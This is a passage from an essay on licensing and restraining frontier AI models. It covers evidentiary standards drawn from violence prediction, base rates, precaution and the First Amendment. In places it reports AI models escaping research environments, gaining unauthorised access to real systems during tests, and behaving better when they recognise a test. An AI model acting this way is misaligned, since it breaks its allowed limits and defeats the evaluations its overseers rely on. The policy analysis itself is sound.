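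Delay mainly hurts people outside the industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that users may capture most of the economic value of frontier AI, so a year's wait for approval could hurt patients and small businesses more than the model's developer. A review as long as the FDA's might also finish after a newer model had made the one under review obsolete. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* maintains that an AI scheme would necessarily be flexible in a way that earlier schemes were not, but the need for speed does not guarantee that flexibility.

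Belfield gives a better reason to expect quick decisions. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year, so the authority would have few applications. It could also do much of its work during the months of training. It should have a deadline. If the model were cleared automatically when time ran out, an understaffed office could let a dangerous one through, but refusing it automatically would punish the company for the office's slowness. Letting only vetted users have the model until the authority decides would reduce both risks.

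The remaining objection to approval before release is that it does not cover models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a research environment, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. A state that wants to prevent such accidents has to regulate training and internal use, which means inspecting laboratories and asking about research that may never become a product. Nozick's reason for doubting licences to train does not apply to a model that can escape on its own.

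The state could begin by requiring companies to report all their internal models, as in Mill's register, and demand a licence only for those found in tests to be capable of breaking out of a sealed environment. The tests would have to be compulsory, because a company could otherwise avoid needing a licence by not testing its models.

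## Setting the standard of evidence

A test that decides which models a company may run or release will sometimes stop a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Officials seldom find out that a model they stopped, or a person they detained, was harmless. In 1966, however, a court decision led New York to move almost a thousand supposedly dangerous patients to ordinary mental hospitals, which let researchers count how many became violent.

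### The Baxstrom patients

A New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of assault and sent him to prison for up to three years. In 1961 officials declared him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a hospital that the state's prison service ran for convicted criminals. They kept him there after his sentence ended because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for a civil hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, because other patients could have a jury decide whether they should be detained.

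New York then moved 967 patients out of Dannemora and a similar hospital, Matteawan. They had spent an average of 14 years in such places. Monahan describes in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* how the civil hospitals that received them prepared by setting up secure wards and teaching staff judo.

These precautions turned out to be largely unnecessary. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) reported on the patients' first four years after the move. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane, and about half left hospital at some point. In a sample of 246 patients, 20 per cent had a record of assault, in hospital or outside. The sample included 121 people who had spent an average of 28 months in the community. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine. According to Monahan, only one of those convictions was for a violent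 crime.

Judged by recorded assaults, the psychiatrists were wrong about four patients in five. The true error rate may be lower, because victims in the American cities Monahan cites reported only 40 to 50 per cent of violent crimes to the police. The patients were also 47 on average, and Steadman warned that they were not typical of the younger people then entering such hospitals.

The psychiatrists' judgement had some value. In the two years before the decision they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6 per cent of those had a recorded assault. The men they approved were about ten years older, so the psychiatrists may simply have preferred older patients. But the low rate suggests that they could roughly rank patients by dangerousness, even though they greatly overestimated how dangerous the patients were.

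Other early studies found the same problem. In one, at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each offender. Of those they predicted to be dangerous, 35 per cent committed a serious assault within five years, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Their predictions were better than chance, but still wrong for about two-thirds of the people they judged dangerous. Predictions in a California study of 7,000 parolees were far worse, with 326 wrong identifications for every correct one.

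Monahan's explanations include the incentives of the person making the prediction. Newspapers report it when a psychiatrist releases a man who then kills someone, but not when a harmless man is kept in hospital. An official who decides whether to clear an AI model faces the same incentives.

Psychologists have since developed tools that score people on such things as age, past violence and drug use. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* concludes that a range of methods now consistently predict violence better than chance. Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen person who becomes violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, combined the results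 for four tools and found averages between 0.64 and 0.72. In the nine studies that reported how many flagged people reoffended violently, the share ranged from 30 to 74 per cent. These results improve on the Baxstrom predictions, though 49 of the 50 studies reviewed had a high risk of bias.

The results also depend on the risk threshold chosen. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested a Swedish tool on 767 discharged patients. If doctors had treated everyone with a predicted risk above 5 per cent as dangerous, they would have flagged 90 per cent of the patients who reoffended violently within two years, but also 65 per cent of those who did not. With a threshold of 20 per cent, they would have wrongly flagged only 7 per cent, but missed 78 per cent of the patients who reoffended violently. Statistics alone cannot show which threshold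 is right, because that depends on what happens to the people above it.

### When most alarms are false

A good test can be wrong about most of the models it flags. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 2 are dangerous. A test that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would flag about 12 models on average, of which about 10 would be safe.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
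|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
| Total | 11.6 | 88.4 | 100 |

About 84 per cent of the flagged models are harmless, even though the test correctly classifies nine in ten dangerous models and nine in ten harmless ones. This is because the base rate, the share of all models that are dangerous, is only 2 per cent. The tenth of harmless models that are wrongly flagged therefore outnumber the dangerous models that are correctly flagged. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent.

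Whether a 16 per cent chance that a model is dangerous is enough to act on depends on whether the state would delay the model or ban it. Suppose a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage. Delaying a harmless model for 60 days costs its developer and users $200 million, and banning it permanently costs them $5 billion.

If the state delays flagged models by 60 days, the harmless ones lose about $2 billion in total. If testers use that time to find and fix the danger in the 1.8 dangerous ones, they prevent $36 billion of damage, so the delay is worthwhile even if they succeed only half the time. A permanent ban would prevent the same $36 billion of damage but destroy $49 billion of value, so the same test result justifies a delay but not a ban.

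A delay is useful only if somebody uses it. Suppose testers spend the 60 days giving the flagged models a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. On average, it would flag 1.62 of the dangerous models and 0.98 of the harmless ones, so 62 per cent of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the state would learn much less from it.

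When the feared harm is large enough, this reasoning leads to the alarming conclusion that even models that pass the test should be banned. If each dangerous model would do $3 trillion of damage, the 0.2 dangerous models expected to pass would do $600 billion, while banning the 88.2 harmless models expected to pass would cost only $441 billion. An official who only adds up expected costs would therefore ban all 100 models.

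A rights-based limit would not allow this. It entitles a developer to a decision based on evidence about its own model, and it requires a minimum probability of danger before the state may take something important, however bad the feared harm. Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The flagged models include more than five harmless ones for each dangerous one, which is far from his ratio. But his standard was for criminal trials, and a company's claim against having its product delayed is weaker than a person's claim against imprisonment. Someone who takes rights seriously could accept a 16 per cent chance of danger as grounds for a 60-day delay, just as police may briefly stop a person on suspicion, and still require a much higher probability for a permanent ban.

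The limit protects developers but leaves potential victims at greater risk. In a later monograph, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, Monahan weighs the patient's right not to be wrongly judged dangerous (a false positive) against the victim's right not to be attacked by a dangerous person whom the experts cleared (a false negative). If the model had a 16 per cent chance of doing $3 trillion of damage, few people would think that the state had to allow its release just because the chance was below 50 per cent. Many defenders of rights make an exception for catastrophes. It is then hard to decide when officials have good enough reason to believe that a catastrophe is possible, because in practice they don't know the base rate.

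### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable estimates

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a usable estimate of the most extreme risk, that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from a physical theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar past events or comparable theory for human extinction by AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and a good record on elections or wars does not show that someone can tell a 1 per cent risk of extinction from a 0.01 per cent risk. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent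 among people with excellent forecasting records.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that using such numbers to justify coercion would be illegitimate. In a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A developer that loses its model is entitled to an explanation that rests on more than some experts' intuition.

Supporters of restraint can answer that the lack of a reliable estimate is no reason to treat the risk as zero. A government that lets companies go ahead is also acting on a guess, and the people who would suffer if it guessed wrong have not agreed to that either. Governments spend money on defence without knowing the probability of war. This answer is partly right, but all taxpayers share the burden of defence spending, while an order against one developer burdens that developer in particular, and whoever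 wants to use force ordinarily has to justify it.

The objection is strongest against a permanent ban that rests only on a general estimate of the probability of extinction. It is much weaker against a delay after a particular model has broken into a computer system, since nobody needs to estimate that probability to see that the model needs further testing. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful whether the risk of extinction is large or negligible, such as more transparency and better defences against misuse, so a developer would have difficulty using their argument to refuse a test.

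### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, a government should not put off preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if waiting might have irreversible consequences. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use this version of the principle in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact contours. Even if the obligation exists, it does not determine which measure a judge should approve, since a state might meet it by paying for better tests.

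*Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes more modestly that regulators still weigh costs against benefits but give the worst outcomes extra weight, because people tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. In the invented example, doubling the weight given to the damage from dangerous models would raise the $36 billion to $72 billion and make a permanent ban worthwhile. So the choice of weight could decide a case, and no test result can show what the weight should be. A legislature should at least choose it openly and in advance, so that an official cannot pick whichever weight justifies the order.

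Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions have risks too. A rule against taking any serious risk would forbid releasing a new drug, which might poison people, and also forbid withholding it, because people might die without it. He keeps a limited version, which he calls the anti-catastrophe principle, for possible catastrophes where people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. In those cases, they should lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein adds that the precaution should be cost-effective and that regulators must look for dangers it might create.

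This principle doesn't require the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But it works best when only one option could end in catastrophe, and with AI several might. If a government bans a model that could have helped researchers stop a pandemic, millions of people may die. A ban may also let a less careful developer abroad take the lead. Officials who decide who may use the most capable AI would hold extraordinary power, which a future government might abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes society more vulnerable if something goes wrong there.

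Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that a catastrophe can be imaginable without being plausible, and that regulators should ignore fears with no known mechanism. That is sensible, but it applies to fears about regulation as well as fears about AI, and judging plausibility brings back some of the guesswork that the principle was supposed to avoid. The principle is most useful when the precaution itself doesn't risk catastrophe. A 60-day delay usually meets that condition because its worst effects are serious but limited, though an indefinite ban on all frontier models might risk catastrophe.

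### The argument that the window is closing

Some people who accept that the evidence is weak still think governments should not wait for better evidence, because by then they may be unable to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

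The argument depends on how much easier it is to control training than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and most such chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres that inspectors could find. The trained model can run on a few chips, and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. A government could order the developer to delete a dangerous model, but it could not easily prove to other governments that no copy remained.

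Better methods also reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today and nothing else changes, the lower rate would reduce it to about 120 chips in four years, and the higher rate to about three chips in two years. Barnett classifies this progress and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. Other obstacles, such as the political influence of AI companies, are reversible. Since nobody may know when the point of no return has come, Barnett recommends acting early.

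A sceptic could object that restrictions can also be irreversible. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would put large groups of chips in monitored data centres and restrict research that makes AI more capable. It mentions regular interviews with researchers as one way to enforce this. An agency with such powers would have staff, a budget and secrets, and might outlast the danger that justified it. And if the only test were whether the state might need a power later, almost any emergency power would pass.

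Barnett's best answer is that keeping an option open is different from using it. A government that tracks chips now can still decide against restricting anyone, and tracking places little burden on developers. This is persuasive, but it means that the limited time left to act mainly supports measures like Mill's register of poison sales, not orders to stop particular models. Downloadable models are an exception because nobody can recall them after release. Officials could reasonably delay the download on weaker evidence while the developer offers the model through its own computers.

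Barnett defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly, to include models that could do catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A broad definition makes predictions look more accurate without making anyone safer. Monahan describes an attempt to predict "assaultive behaviour" in which 16 per cent of the people flagged were flagged correctly when the term meant homicide, assault and rape. The figure rose to 53 per cent when the term also covered offences such as robbery, weapon offences and disturbing the peace. A judge who hears that most flagged models are dangerous should therefore ask what those models are likely to do.

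### What tests of AI models can show in late 2026

Models are easier to assess than people in one way, because testers can put the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is direct evidence of what the model can do. But the testers had deliberately given it internet access and the safeguards against hacking were off, so the result does not establish how often it would misbehave with those safeguards in place.

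Testers find it much harder to show what a model cannot do than what it can. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. In June METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of what Anthropic had told it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, and that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not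 intend, from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or in how it had trained the models, so their conclusion may not hold for a more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

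These reviews are good evidence against an official's claim that current models are likely to cause a catastrophe, but they give little support to a developer's claim to have ruled one out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supports the same conclusion. It says that these models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge.

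Developers can also miss incidents that have already happened. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

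A more basic problem is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. When the UK AI Security Institute investigated the Mythos 5 incident, it found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or merely better at recognising tests. Recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour, and Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the Institute told it the target was a real person.

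Suppose that, in the invented example, dangerous models detect the test half the time and then behave perfectly. The test now catches only 45 per cent of them, so 92 per cent of the flagged models are harmless. More seriously, a pass becomes much weaker evidence of safety. With the original test, a pass reduced the chance that a model was dangerous from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but now it reduces it only to 1.2 per cent. A second test would not help much if the models detected that one as well.

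### Who should have to prove what

Because the tests leave so much open, many cases will depend on which side bears the burden of proof, and so loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In American law, the state usually bears this burden when it detains someone as dangerous. The bail law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Salerno* requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a bare probability but less than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court set the same standard for committing people to mental hospitals. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to provide such proof.

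If the state had to show only that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a single flag in the invented example would not be enough, since it means a 16 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Two independent flags would be enough, since they raise the chance to 62 per cent. They would still fall short of clear and convincing evidence if that means about 75 per cent, as some judges think. This higher standard protects developers well, but a state that had to meet it before ordering even a short delay would seldom be able to act in time. The state would also depend on its opponent for evidence, because the developer has the model and most of the test results.

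Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, solves that problem, but it penalises the developer for weaknesses in the tests. Suppose the law required developers to show that a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. With the original test, a pass would meet that standard. If models detected the test half the time, a pass would leave a 1.2 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, and the state would have to refuse all 98 harmless models because of a fault in the test.

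The duty to produce evidence is different from the burden of persuading the judge. A developer can reasonably be required to run the available tests, hand over the results and explain its safeguards, even if no one suspects its model is dangerous. It should also have to prove that it has met the published terms of a licence, since it knows what it has done. But when the state wants to stop a particular model, it should have to persuade the judge that the model is dangerous. Specific evidence, such as a failed test, could be enough for a short delay. To keep the model off the market indefinitely, the state should need clear and convincing evidence that the model would do serious harm in real-world use.

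The judge also needs to see evidence the developer would prefer to keep private. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing the work. A court should not have to rely on a developer choosing not to use such a right. It can protect trade secrets by reading the results in private, and if a developer refuses to hand them over, the court can reasonably infer that they were bad.

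## Checking whether the restraint falls on speech

A state that wants to keep a model off the market may have to prove much more if a court regards the model as speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and American judges apply it most strictly to prior restraint. A court that would uphold a safety rule for cars might therefore strike down a similar rule for language models. How far the protection extends depends on why judges distrust prior restraint and which part of a developer's work the state is trying to stop.

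### Why American law distrusts prior restraint

Suppose one law punishes anyone who publishes instructions for making a nerve agent, and another requires everyone who writes about chemistry to get an official's permission first. Both laws are meant to keep the instructions from the public, but the second also delays every harmless chemistry textbook.

Thomas Emerson, a law professor at Yale, explained in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) why permission systems are usually worse for speech than prosecution after publication. They cover everything people want to publish, whereas prosecutors pursue only a few cases. An official can suppress a book by refusing permission or not replying, while a prosecutor has to convince a jury. The public cannot judge the official's decision because it has not seen the book. Emerson also thought people whose job is censorship will find things to censor.

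These reasons are about officials who grant licences, but American courts also treat a judge's injunction against publishing as a prior restraint. Vincent Blasi defended this in *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981), arguing that licences and injunctions both require someone to judge a work in the abstract, before readers have responded to it, and that both treat publishing as an abnormally dangerous activity. Another, procedural reason is that people who disobey an injunction usually cannot defend themselves by arguing that it was unconstitutional, as they could if they were prosecuted under a statute. People under an injunction therefore have to keep quiet until they win an appeal.

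In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), John Jeffries accepted the case against licensing by officials but thought that judges should stop treating injunctions as specially suspect. An injunction bars one publisher from printing specific material, while a vague criminal law can frighten thousands of people into silence. In his view, courts should ask how much legitimate speech a law suppresses and pay less attention to whether it does so before or after publication.

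Jeffries seems right that timing is a poor measure of how much speech is lost. But a publisher under an injunction can lose a great deal while waiting for an appeal, since both news and AI models go out of date. Emerson's reasons are strongest against an agency that must approve every model and weaker against a single order that a judge has reviewed. Like Blackstone's rule, the debate is mostly about speech that courts can deal with afterwards, so it is less useful for downloadable models.

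### Near, Freedman and the Pentagon Papers

In 1927 Jay Near and Howard Guilford started *The Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting a gangster. Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred the two men from publishing one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. The officials could sue for libel, but the state could not make a publisher prove to a judge that his charges were true and his motives good before he could keep publishing. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

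*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) was about a licensing system. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction without forbidding film licensing altogether. Instead, it required several safeguards:

- The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time.
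- The censor, not the exhibitor, must prove that the law allows the state to ban the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

These rules suggest that an AI licensing authority that misses its deadline should have to take the case to a judge. That way, a missed deadline would not automatically approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one indefinitely. But the Court does not require all these safeguards for every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for park events with more than 50 people because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Such a scheme still needs clear standards and access to a court.

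The best-known case arose in June 1971, when *The New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government asked the courts to stop the *Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the material. Less than three weeks after the first article, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In its joint opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion.

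Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, thought that publishing some of the documents would do harm, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats this standard as the Court's rule, as lawyers often do. Only those two justices signed the opinion, though the majority needed both their votes. White pointed out that Congress had not authorised injunctions of this kind, so a government with statutory authority might have a stronger case.

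### The hydrogen-bomb article

Eight years later the government had a statute to rely on. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never had access to secret documents. He had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was hindering public debate about nuclear weapons. While experts were checking the draft, a copy reached the Department of Energy, which offered to rewrite the sensitive parts. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government sued to block publication.

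The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act also lets a court forbid people to disclose it. In 1979, the government asked a court to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with considerable resources could build the bomb, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

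Warren then weighed the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, while wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted the injunction, comparing the article to a report of troop movements in wartime.

Comparing Morland's article to a troopship's sailing date is weak, because an enemy who learns the date can attack the ship that day, but a government that read the article would still have had to design, build and use a bomb. Warren found that the danger was immediate enough to meet Stewart's test, but the way he weighed wrongly granting an injunction against wrongly refusing one would have favoured an injunction even if the article had raised the risk of nuclear war by one in a billion. Officials who reasoned this way about AI would ban even models that had passed their tests.

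The injunction ended within months. Officials had mistakenly put detailed reports about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, and a researcher found them. Warren still refused to lift the order. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out similar information in a long letter to a senator. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter, and the next day the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

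No higher court ruled on the injunction, so the decision carries little authority. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The case shows that an injunction is of little use once other people can supply the same information. If one researcher can work out an idea from public sources, another probably can too. Nobody can work out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that way, so a rival would have to steal them or pay for its own training run. An order against releasing weights could therefore stay effective much longer than an order against a research paper.

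### Papers and source code

An order against an AI developer may affect anything from a paper on training methods to a chatbot's answers. What the government must show in court depends on how the judge classifies the restriction.

| What the government does | What it usually has to show |
|---|---|
| Forbids a publication in advance because of its content | A danger so grave, direct and immediate that it overcomes a heavy presumption against the order |
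| Restricts speech because of its content in some other way | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law ("strict scrutiny") |
| Restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest and a burden on speech not much greater than that interest requires ("intermediate scrutiny") |
| Regulates conduct that is not speech | A rational basis |

A research paper is plainly speech, but that does not protect it in every case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach listed terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* infers that the state may restrict speech to prevent future harm without proving that an attack is imminent. But the law in *Holder* covered only speech coordinated with those groups, and anyone could still say the same things independently.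 The decision would therefore support a ban on advising a terrorist group about AI better than a ban on publishing a research paper.

Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is harder to classify because it both explains an idea and makes a computer carry it out. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission for both. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

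This decision is the origin of the slogan "code is speech", but it no longer binds any court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they could rule (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* is therefore wrong to imply that the decision still binds courts in the Ninth Circuit. The paper's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point.

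*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still valid precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials would let him export the code without a licence in a printed book chapter, but not in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

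The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that everything conveys information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank is an excellent way to show how to rob one. Kerr is right that conveying information about itself cannot be enough to make something speech. But programmers do publish code so that others can read and criticise it, which distinguishes publishing code from robbing a bank. It makes more sense to ask how people use a particular piece of code than whether code in general is speech.

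The Third Circuit took roughly this approach in February 2026. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give them to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because its complaint did not say enough about the files for the judges to tell whether the First Amendment covered them. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that it is expressive, and told the Court that the appeals courts were split.

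Under the Third Circuit's approach, an AI researcher who publishes a training program to explain a method would have a good claim to protection. A company that sends the same program to a data centre just to run it would have a much weaker one.

### Model weights

Weights look more like a machine part than an explanation. Rozenshtein compares a few lines of source code, which anyone who knows some Python can follow, with the weights of a small model, which mean nothing even to an expert. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* agrees and likens weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates a program into. It wrongly says that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in Bernstein's case; the judges expressly left that question open.

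One reply is that weights are scientific data. A seismograph's raw output is also unreadable, yet it would be strange if a government could freely stop geologists from exchanging it. Rozenshtein answers that people use weights chiefly to run models, not to describe the world. This is true of most people who download a model, but some researchers need the weights to study how the model works, which they cannot do through a chat window. A rule that let these researchers share weights with each other would be easier to defend than a ban on all sharing.

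Users may also have a First Amendment claim. A government could not justify banning a video game on the ground that nobody can read the object code on the disc. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, but notes that most people use them through online services and don't need the weights. Online access would not satisfy someone who wants a model that no company can monitor or alter. Rozenshtein also accepts that someone might release weights to protest regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could win under a test close to intermediate scrutiny.

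A court would probably look at why the state wanted to stop the release. If testers had found that a model could break into computers, an order against publishing its weights would target what the model does. If an official blocked the download because the model criticised the president, it should hardly matter that nobody can read the weights.

### What a model writes

A chatbot's words look like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Salib (2024) argues that the First Amendment does not protect them, largely because developers neither choose nor foresee what a model will say in a particular conversation. Salib also surveys rival views, including that the words belong to the programmers and that nothing in existing law rules out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. An article in Lawfare argues that laws on large language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny.

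TechFreedom, an American think tank, avoids much of this dispute by relying on the rights of readers. Its paper *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened Americans' right to receive what they wanted to read. The paper also cites a 1959 decision that a bookseller could not be held strictly liable for obscene books, because strict liability would lead him to stock only books he had inspected, leaving his customers less to choose from. Similarly, a developer who fears punishment for a model's answers may make it refuse many harmless questions.

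Barthold also argues that developers act as editors. They choose a model's training data and decide what the model should refuse to do. In 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and people blamed Google, which then changed the system. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they decide which posts to show. Barthold thinks the same reasoning covers AI companies.

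*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* replies to the argument about readers by saying that the crash of a falling tree is not speech just because someone may hear it. This is a poor comparison for a chatbot that answers a question about an election, because a reader can weigh and reject the claims in the answer, and a government that could forbid such answers would have great power over political debate. The comparison is better when no person reads the output. The commands OpenAI's models sent when they broke into Hugging Face acted directly on computers, so no reader lost anything the First Amendment protects.

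The Second Circuit drew a similar line in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a case about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers intended customers to follow the signals without thinking for themselves, and the court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the sellers from registering with a regulator. As people let AI agents do more of their work, more of what models write will resemble those signals. But the same model can write both essays and commands, so an order that stops the whole model will affect both.

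In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's words as speech. A mother had sued Character.AI after her teenage son talked to one of its chatbots and then killed himself. The judge doubted that the chatbot's words reflected any human's expressive choice. Barthold objects that this reasoning would also cast doubt on whether Jackson Pollock's paintings count as speech, since Pollock did not choose where every drop of paint fell. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

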